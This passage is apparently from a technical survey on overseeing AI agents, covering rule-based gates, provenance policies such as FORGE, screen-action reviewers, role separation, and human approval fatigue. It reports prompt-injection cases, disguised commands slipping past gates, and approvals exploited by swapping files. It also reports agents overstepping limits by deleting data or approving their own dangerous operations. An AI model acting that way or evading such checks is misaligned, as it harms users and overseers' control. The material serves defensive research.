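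Agents also have no fear of punishment. Employees with security clearances sign an agreement that the organisation can use records of their activity against them in criminal or administrative proceedings. NIST has government systems display a warning about criminal and civil penalties at login, but says the warning is unnecessary where there is no human interface. A developer could paste the same warning into an agent's system prompt, but the agent has no job, savings or liberty to lose. Sanctions may still encourage the people who deploy agents to configure them carefully.

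WorkOS, which sells login software, argues in *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026) that insider-threat programmes look for motives, such as debt or resentment, which agents don't have. The article quotes a Google DeepMind review of about a million coding-agent runs, in which most flagged events came from misinterpretation or overeagerness. The contrast with people is smaller than this suggests. The Ponemon Institute attributed 53% of insider incidents to negligence and 27% to malicious insiders, so a search for motives would already miss most of the human cases. An overeager agent is more like a careless employee than a spy, and neither sanctions nor looking for motives does much to prevent carelessness.

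Some of an agent's actions never pass through a tool call that a check can pause. For example, a background process can keep acting after the call that started it has ended. People can leave scripts running overnight too, but a coding agent writes and runs scripts as a normal part of its work.

Agents are easier to oversee than employees if the organisation controls the harness, checks calls before they run and gives each agent its own narrow access. An organisation that gives agents its employees' logins and relies on reading the logs afterwards will find the agents harder to oversee.

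### Agents that work through a screen

Some agents use a computer much as a person does. The harness gives the model a screenshot, and the model replies with a click, a keystroke or some text to type. The harness can hold a proposal such as `click(412, 305)` like any other tool call, but a reviewer can't tell what the click would do without seeing the screen. The same click could press "Cancel" in one window and "Delete all" in another, so an explicit proposal loses most of its advantage.

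Christodorescu and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to write security rules for clicks and keystrokes. Their sandbox for browser agents, ceLLMate, checks web requests instead. To delete a branch, for example, the browser must send the website a request, whatever the agent clicks, and that request describes the action far better than a pair of coordinates. The method relies on website developers to supply information about their sites, and it would not cover a desktop program that changes a local file. It also gives up the chance to inspect the agent's decision early, because it checks the request on its way to the resource, the same point at which permissions apply to people.

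The alternative is to have a reviewer model interpret the screen. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested this on 324 proposed actions. For each action, the reviewer received the user's original instruction, the proposed action, a screenshot and an accessibility tree (a structured list of the buttons, text and other elements on the screen). It labeled the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. Human annotators had set the correct labels using the same information.

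Some of the actions were ordinary steps from agents doing tasks in OSWorld, an existing collection of desktop tasks. For others, the researchers interrupted an agent partway through a task and had a second model propose a step towards a different goal, which was sometimes deliberately unsafe. The last 58 came from tasks in which the researchers had planted a hazard.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 79.9% of labels correct, ahead of GPT 5.1 at 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 60.2%. About a quarter of the actions that Gemini allowed should have been blocked. It labelled every ordinary OSWorld step correctly, but only half of the 58 actions from tasks with planted hazards. A reviewer that allowed all 58 would have scored 53%, because 31 of them were fine.

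A reviewer's score on one set of screen actions is evidently a poor guide to its score on another. The developers of a reviewer called DeAction reported 84% accuracy on their own benchmark, but with the same underlying model it reached 58% here. It classified only 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also ran complete tasks to find out whether a reviewer improved the outcome. They built 45 tasks from 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete. They changed only the computer's contents and always left a safe way to finish. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the researchers added other browsing history that the agent should preserve. Clearing all the history is quicker and also removes the YouTube entries. Software then checked the final files, settings and permissions, so the score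 did not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's behaviour.

When the Gemini reviewer blocked an action, it told the agent why, and the agent could try again twice before the run ended.

| Outcome of the 45 tasks | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed with a safety violation | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 4.4% |

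The reviewer turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another. It also stopped a run that had previously succeeded, so the share of safe completions didn't change. Differences of one or two tasks are too small to distinguish a small benefit from none. A large benefit is unlikely for this pairing, since 15 of the original 17 violations still happened. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may read screens better.

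Judging one step at a time probably made the reviewer's task harder. Opening a "clear history" menu is sensible whether the agent goes on to delete only the YouTube entries or everything. The browsing history worth keeping may not be on the screen at that moment. A reviewer with access to the browser's stored data could check what a click would delete, but a reviewer with only a screenshot can't.

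### Separating the agent from its approver

Two-person approval works because a person can't approve their own request. A developer can try to get the same protection with little effort by telling the agent to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing tested this instruction on Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, using 150 cases with five attempts at each. When an operation was plainly dangerous, such as deleting protected files, the models permitted it in 349 of 447 readable answers (78.1%).

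The 78.1% figure counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that nobody else is there to answer and the agent grants its own request. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% because it never refused outright, although it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its answers across all types of case. A person answering such requests would have stopped some of the dangerous operations. The result is good evidence against letting an agent approve its own actions, but it doesn't show that the models would have run 78.1% of the operations without asking.

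Jing's alternative divides the work among four roles:

- The planner, which is the agent's side of the system, drafts an action.
- A policy gate applies 17 fixed rules and returns allow, ask or deny.
- An executor runs the action only after checking that the approval is valid.
- An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent can't write to the gate, the rules or the log. If nobody answers an "ask" in time, the system refuses the action.

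The main test used 54 harmless tasks and 117 commands that disguised a forbidden operation by writing it in an unusual form. Requests for approval again counted as permission.

| Configuration | Disguised commands permitted | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

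The three models with only the written instruction were tested on a smaller sample of the disguised commands and permitted between 89.8% and 100% of them. The samples differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Separating the roles accounts for only part of the benefit. Adding the sandbox cut the permitted share from 30.8% to 7.7%, and a sandbox restricts an agent even if nobody has divided up the approvals.

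The 7.7% came from a simulation of the sandbox, so Jing also ran some of the commands against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because none of the five were among the commands the simulation had predicted would succeed. Three deleted files inside the agent's workspace. One deleted a file outside it, because the sandbox restricted writing on every disk volume but deletion only on the volume that held the workspace. Showing that a sandbox blocks one kind of operation is evidently weak evidence that it blocks others.

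Six of the 54 useful tasks (11.1%) were refused, none of them by the gate. The gate allowed work in the temporary folder as well as the workspace, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the current working directory, so some actions passed the gate and then failed. An organisation could probably prevent some of these refusals by making the two boundaries match. The 11.1% doesn't include the time people would spend answering approval requests about harmless tasks, because a request for approval counts as execution.

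The tests also exposed weaknesses in the approvals. At first, the executor checked that an approved action still had the same description, but didn't check the file it was about to run. In two of seven tests, someone could change the file after approval and delete a decoy. The executor now compares a digital fingerprint of the file with the one recorded at approval. This raised the share of blocked attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%. An early version also let an agent use an approval more than once, so the executor itself now marks each approval as used.

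Another fault made the system look safer than it was. A programming error caused two kinds of structured request to fail every time, and the software reported each failure as a denial. A test that counted only blocked attacks would have recorded any attack using those requests as correctly blocked. Tests of a check therefore need to include harmless actions that should succeed as well as dangerous ones that should be blocked.

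Jing built both the defence and the benchmark and ran them on a single Windows machine, so other attacks and other systems could give quite different numbers. Jing also did not study collusion between agents. With people, rotating the approvers makes collusion harder, but rotating among copies of one model would do little if the same bad argument works on all of them. The gate in this design avoids that problem because it is ordinary code and arguments don't affect its decisions, but it can only apply the rules that somebody thought to write.

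## Checking actions against fixed rules

A rule-based check is ordinary code that decides whether a tool call may run. It extracts features from the call, such as the tool's name, the folder a file is in or the domain of an email address. It checks them against conditions written in advance, then returns allow, deny or ask. The same features always produce the same verdict, so developers can test the rules before relying on them.

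Here is a short policy for an agent that reads files and sends email at a small company:

```
check(call):
    if call.tool is "read_file":
        if full_path(call.path) is inside /work:    return allow
        return deny
    if call.tool is "send_email":
        if domain(call.to) is "ourfirm.example":    return allow
        return ask
    return deny
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a supplier's proposal and email the summary to Lena, who works at another company. The agent calls `read_file` on `/work/proposal.txt`, and the policy allows it. If the agent then tried to read `/home/ana/passwords.txt`, the policy would deny the call because the file is outside the work folder.

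The email to `lena@partner.example` is harder to check. It is what the user wanted if the user typed that address, but it could send company information to an attacker if the address came from an instruction hidden in the proposal. The call is identical in both cases, so a rule that examines only the call must treat them alike. Allowing the call lets the attack through, denying it blocks ordinary work, and asking for approval means a person has to review every email to another company.

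A better rule would use the address's provenance, meaning where it came from:

```
if call.to appears in the user's request:          return allow
if call.to came from a document the agent read:    return deny
return ask
```

This version needs a record of the conversation and of everything the agent has read. It also makes a mistake if the user asks the agent to reply to whatever address the proposal gives.

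### Rules about a single call

Several research systems provide a small language for writing rules. In the one that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe, each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also have a new colleague called Bob. This rule guards against a mix-up:

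```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule runs before any transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent pauses for the user's confirmation when the recipient isn't a family member. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a predefined action or tell the model to re-examine its plan. Re-examination gives no guarantee, because it leaves the decision to a model.

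Wang and colleagues' rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents. They also prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of simulated robot tasks and every traffic violation in the self-driving scenarios. The tests covered known hazards that the researchers had written rules for, so the results are weak evidence about hazards that nobody anticipated.

*Progent* (2025) describes rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet all the rule's conditions. For example, a company could allow `send_email` only when the recipient is on its client list. A rule can also specify a fallback for a blocked call.

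Progent can also determine whether a change to the policy widens or narrows the agent's access. It uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. In effect, the solver looks for a call *c* such that

new(*c*) and not old(*c*),

which is a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, the change gives the agent no additional access. Software can then apply narrower policies automatically and hold wider ones until a person approves them. If planted text led the agent to request more recipients, the solver would classify the request as widening regardless of the reason the agent gave.

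### Rules about where data came from

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, a system that applies rules to an agent's history. FORGE records each message, tool call and result in a graph whose arrows show which events may have influenced others. Developers write these rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. In plain words, the FORGE policy for this case is:

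```
tainted(e)  if e is untrusted input
tainted(e)  if e depends on d, and tainted(d)
secret(e)   if e is sensitive input
secret(e)   if e depends on d, and secret(d)
deny(a)     if a sends data outside, and tainted(a), and secret(a)
```

The second and fourth lines pass each label along a chain of any length. The email depends on both documents, so it gets both labels and FORGE denies it. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, this rule would not block the email.

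FORGE assumes that everything the model writes depends on every message in its context. Once an agent reads one untrusted document, FORGE treats all the agent's later output as tainted, even if the document had no effect on it. How much this caution limits the agent depends on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. The FIDES policy forbids any consequential action once untrusted content is in the context. The researchers' own provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source.

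The agent used GPT-4o, and in the runs below the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tools chosen in advance by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

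The provenance policy stopped nearly as many attacks as FIDES and completed almost twice as many tasks, but it still lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 21 percentage points. Choosing the tools in advance let through more attacks than the provenance policy but completed 11 percentage points more of the harmless tasks. It could be better where a successful attack would do little damage.

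AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when the agent only attempts the action. Without the attempts that FORGE blocked, the provenance policy's attack success rate falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining cases involved the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE didn't check.

FORGE can also enforce approvals. Palumbo and colleagues tested it on a group of agents that look up drug-safety information and need a supervisor's permission to query a government database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs with instructions alone, and none with FORGE. They answered every question correctly in both conditions.

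### Facts supplied by a model

Code can read a recipient's address, but it can't always tell whether the user meant that recipient. ActGov, a system from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to extract such facts and leaves the decision to fixed rules. The model must choose each answer from a short list, such as "trusted" or "untrusted" for the source of an argument. Ordinary code supplies the facts that need no interpretation, such as the tool's name and whether an approval is outstanding.

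The rules have three layers. The first limits each task to the tools and resources it needs. The second bans certain actions in every task, such as sending data out in response to planted text. The third sets conditions for uncertain cases, such as when an action's target is unclear.

Before deployment, a language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, sample tasks and past failures. A solver then searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would violate a stated security requirement. Because each fact has only a few possible values, the search can cover every combination. However, the solver can't check whether the facts will be right. If the model labels an attacker's address as the user's, the rules may allow an email to that address.

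Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov and Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which harmless tasks often require the agent to follow instructions from outside sources. These results are for agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
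| AgentDojo, Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo, ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn, none | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn, ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |

With this model, Progent completed more AgentDojo tasks than ActGov, but ActGov completed more with the other three models tested. On AgentDyn, Progent lost most of its usefulness with every model. An agent often has to take a filename or an address from something it has read, and rules fixed too early block that.

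ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because its developers refined its rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases before testing on the other half. When they applied the rules developed for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. ActGov's rules therefore seem to need substantial work for each new kind of task.

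Even perfect rules can lead to wrong decisions if a model extracts a fact incorrectly. Suppose a rule blocks an email only if it contains a secret and its address came from an untrusted source. If the model detects each fact 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the rule catches about 90% of dangerous emails (0.95 × 0.95). Suppose instead that a rule allows an email only when the model confirms that the user supplied the address. If the model overlooks the address in the user's request, the rule blocks a harmless email. Attacks can still get through if the model wrongly confirms that the user supplied the address.

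In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the policy as a Python function, along with conditions that must hold before and after it runs. A verifier tries to prove that the function meets those conditions and returns any counterexample to the model for correction. At runtime, another model call supplies the function's arguments by reading the agent's input and output, so the proof does not guarantee that those arguments are correct.

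On a benchmark of rules about what particular users may do on websites, the GPT-4o version judged 95.1% of cases correctly. It caught 99% of violations, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were permissible. Because the verifier had checked the code, the errors probably came from the extracted arguments or from conditions that misstated the rules.

Developers can drop questions that a model answers badly. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which uses code to check facts in tool records and a model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. JevAct's developers compiled 86 questions for an airline's customer-service agent and dropped 17 because the model kept reporting violations in too many sample calls. Dropping questions reduces false alarms but also removes whatever protection they gave.

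With JevAct, four of the six models tested completed a larger share of the airline tasks in all three attempts, and the other two completed a smaller share. After rejecting two proposals, JevAct stops checking and lets the next one run. This prevents endless loops, but an agent can still carry out a rejected action by proposing it again.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. These properties require that something bad never happens, so the monitor can't enforce a requirement that something good will eventually happen.

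Formally, let *G* be the set of acceptable runs. *G* is a safety property if every unacceptable run *r* has some step *i* after which no continuation *t* can make it acceptable:

*r* ∉ *G* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every *t*, *r*[1..*i*] followed by *t* ∉ *G*.

A monitor can halt a program just before a step that would break a rule. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and if so, halt the program when it tries to send a message.

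Now suppose a company requires its agent to read back every file it writes, to check the result. Until the run ends, the agent might still read the file, so the monitor can't conclude that the agent has broken the rule. Computer scientists call such a requirement a liveness property.

Adding a deadline to a rule that the agent must eventually do something can turn the rule into a safety property. For example, if the agent must read a file back before writing another, a monitor can refuse the second write until the agent has done so. The monitor can't make the agent read the file, but a harness could run the read itself. Later research showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

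Schneider also showed that a monitor can't enforce an exact ban on information flow. Whether a secret influenced an email depends partly on what the email would have contained with a different secret, and one run doesn't reveal that. So a monitor has to enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless actions. FORGE's labels work this way, which helps explain why the FIDES policy completed so few tasks.

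*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) handles the two kinds of requirement separately. For safety requirements, its monitor adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and checks whether the resulting sequence would break a rule. For instance, an airline agent can't cancel a reservation until it has confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any part of it.

For liveness, the agent first writes a plan in a small programming language. A verifier checks that every path through the plan includes the required follow-up actions, such as reading back a file. If it finds a fault, the agent gets up to eight attempts to repair the plan. By default, the agent can depart from the plan while working, so Soteria also checks at the end of the task for required follow-up actions that the agent hasn't taken.

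He and colleagues tested Soteria against several other checks, including AgentSpec with the same rules translated into its format. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer under a written company policy. Toolathlon contains longer tasks involving files and other tools. These results are for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks and check | Completed | Completed without a violation | Violations |
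|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, none | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 |
| Airline, AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 7 |
| Airline, Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 |
| Retail, none | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 |
| Retail, AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | 13 |
| Retail, Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 |
| Toolathlon, none | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 |
| Toolathlon, AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | 30 |
| Toolathlon, Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0 |

Agents using Soteria committed no violations with any of the four models tested, but this covers only the rules the researchers had encoded. When He and colleagues removed the monitor and kept the verified plans, agents based on GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks.

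The gains in task completion are less certain. Palumbo and colleagues measured 88.4% on the same retail tasks for the older Claude Opus 4.5 without any check, far above the 53.5% in this table. The lower figure comes from He and colleagues, who ran their models at low reasoning effort and used a different simulated customer, which may have made the unchecked agent look unusually weak. On the airline tasks, run five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

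### When blocking an action helps the task

Blocking actions usually lowers task success somewhat, but it can help when the blocked action would have made the task fail. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this on the 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench. The airline's tools accept any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. If an agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the tool reports success and the agent may tell the customer that the cancellation went through. In 78% of the failures Reddy and colleagues observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

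They added four simple checks, or gates, that read the database before the agent changes it:

- A cancellation must meet the airline's rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
- A baggage change must respect the customer's allowance.
- The number of passengers can't change.
- The agent must read a record before changing it.

With GPT-4o mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs, three times as large, gave almost the same improvement. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

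The gain came mostly from the tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on those 26 tasks rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives the overall gain:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 12.4 points.

In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16. The gate reads the booking record, so the customer's claims do not affect its check.

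The gates varied greatly in accuracy. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, whereas 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were wrong. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. But removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered success by only two points, so its contribution is uncertain.

The newer GPT-5.2 still improved on these tasks with the same gates, from 61.2% to 71.6%, although Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment. Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE gave GPT-5.2 a similar gain, from 63.0% to 77.5%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, so stronger agents may benefit less.

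Gates didn't help where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a drop that could be due to chance. One of the retail gates also had a bug that rejected corrected requests. On a benchmark of tool use where bad calls usually return errors, the gate never blocked anything.

A correct block can also leave the agent stuck. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts. What the harness does after a denial therefore matters, and Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaged the results over four kinds of attack:

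| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop the tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the tool call, explain and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

An explanation alone left the agent free to go ahead, and some attacks succeeded. Combining the explanation with a block stopped every attack and preserved the most useful work. Similarly, agents in the ActPlane tests recovered far more often when they received a reason.

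### Who writes the rules

Writing rules by hand means turning a policy written for human readers into exact conditions. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of their three benchmarks, using a model to produce first drafts. They produced 24 rules for the airline benchmark, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon, but still found missing or incorrect rules while auditing the results. A real company's policies would probably take much longer, and someone would have to update the rules whenever a tool or policy changed.

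Models can write more of the rules, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for simulated robots. Of the actions these rules flagged as dangerous, 95.56% were dangerous, but the rules flagged only 70.96% of all dangerous actions. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the researchers' rules prevented them in all the scenarios tested.

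A poor rule-writer can also make rules too strict. Zhang and colleagues had three models each write a set of ActGov rules without human review. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded under any set, but the agent completed 53.3% of harmless tasks with the best set and only about 30% with the other two.

When a model translates a policy from ordinary language into rules, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy corresponds to at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. Datalog also lets developers search for contradictory or duplicate rules before deployment. None of these checks reveals a requirement that the original policy left out.

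The effect of a missing rule depends on whether the policy allows or denies actions by default. If it allows them, a missing rule lets a dangerous action through, as with the text-matching gate in Jing's tests. If it denies them, a missing rule blocks useful work, as when ActGov's rules were tested on an unfamiliar benchmark. Denying by default is safer when actions are hard to undo, provided someone reviews the refusals and adds the missing permissions. Otherwise, users may get around repeated refusals by giving the agent much broader access than it needs.

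## Asking a person to approve an action

When fixed rules can't determine whether an action is what the user wanted, the harness can ask a person. In the small company's policy, for example, the email to Lena produces the verdict "ask". Asking protects the company only if the person notices a bad request and the harness runs exactly what the person approved.

### The steps of an approval

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, bases the decision to ask for approval on the type of action, the resource it affects, and signals such as the time of day or a recent anomaly. An agent might read data freely, need one person's approval for low-risk changes, and need stricter approval to move money, delete data or contact outsiders. AWS advises against letting a language model classify actions if it reads the untrusted material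 in the request, because planted text could lead it to rate a dangerous action as low-risk.

For the branch deletion, a rule could match any push that deletes a remote branch. The harness would then hold the call and show it to the programmer. The programmer can't judge the call from the command alone, so AWS would also show the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences. A good prompt here would name the three branches, say who last worked on each, and state whether the team could restore them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone, so that irreversible actions can carry stronger warnings.

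The agent waits while the person decides. In one of Amazon's services, the workflow pauses and issues a token, which an approval application uses to send back the reviewer's answer. If nobody answers within the time limit set by the developer, the software can try a second reviewer or a manager. If that fails, it should normally block the action.

Finally, the software records who decided, what they decided, which operation it concerned, and when the request was sent and answered. Besides their use in compliance, the times can help detect careless approvals, since people who regularly approve long requests within two seconds are probably not reading them.

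### How often people catch a dangerous command

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a reviewer model decides instead of a person.

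The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. Having both a person and auto mode check every command would therefore have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

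Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

The study has several limits. Anthropic makes auto mode and published the result while explaining why it was becoming the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a destructive command, and a programmer with months of work on the machine might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. These limits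 make the exact rates uncertain, but they probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure is hard to interpret because most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they do read some requests. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, which takes a different kind of attention from spotting a dangerous command.

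Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and may use the two modes for different work.

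Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow every shell command at 5% and rules that allow a whole interpreter, such as Python, at another 43%. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent because an interpreter can run almost any code. Sixty-two percent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

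*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this habit to actual damage. The paper covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some cases involved both. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

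Frequent approval is also poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that frequent approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. Software that widens an agent's permissions after a long run of approvals could therefore be responding to the user's fatigue.

### Explaining the action better

Some dangerous requests look harmless even to an attentive person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the filename are all acceptable. To see the problem, the reviewer has to connect the attachment with the copying of invoice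 rows several steps earlier.

The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The last two prompts in the table contained the same facts, but the final one also combined them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer still had to judge whether that was acceptable.

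| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better prompts cut unsafe approvals by more than half, mostly by adding facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it was estimated to reduce unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Volunteers with the fullest prompts took about twice as long to decide as those with the short description.

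Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The volunteers had no other task, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A programmer who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones has much less reason to look closely, so the 24.2% is probably optimistic for everyday work.

The prompts also depended on correct information about an action's consequences. Monitoring software would have to identify those consequences, and when Hossain and colleagues tested the software separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who came to rely on its statements could easily approve the violations it missed. The statements also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests when the prompt stated the consequence and 7 of 30 when it showed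 the log.

### Asking less often

Another approach is to ask fewer questions and hope that people take each one more seriously. For example, the person can review the agent's plan, which replaces many small decisions with one larger one. If the plan for the branch task reads "find old branches and delete them from the server", the programmer can correct the misunderstanding before the agent deletes anything, by replying that only the local copies should be deleted.

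However, a plan written before the agent has listed the branches can't name the ones it will delete. The agent may also depart from the plan, either by mistake or because of something it reads later, so the harness still needs to check individual calls. Anthropic's experiment didn't hide dangerous steps in plans, so we can't infer from the 39% rejection rate how many a person would catch there.

Standing rules can also reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each person supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model to review the actions, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for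 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group asked to approve every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in the group with rules, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

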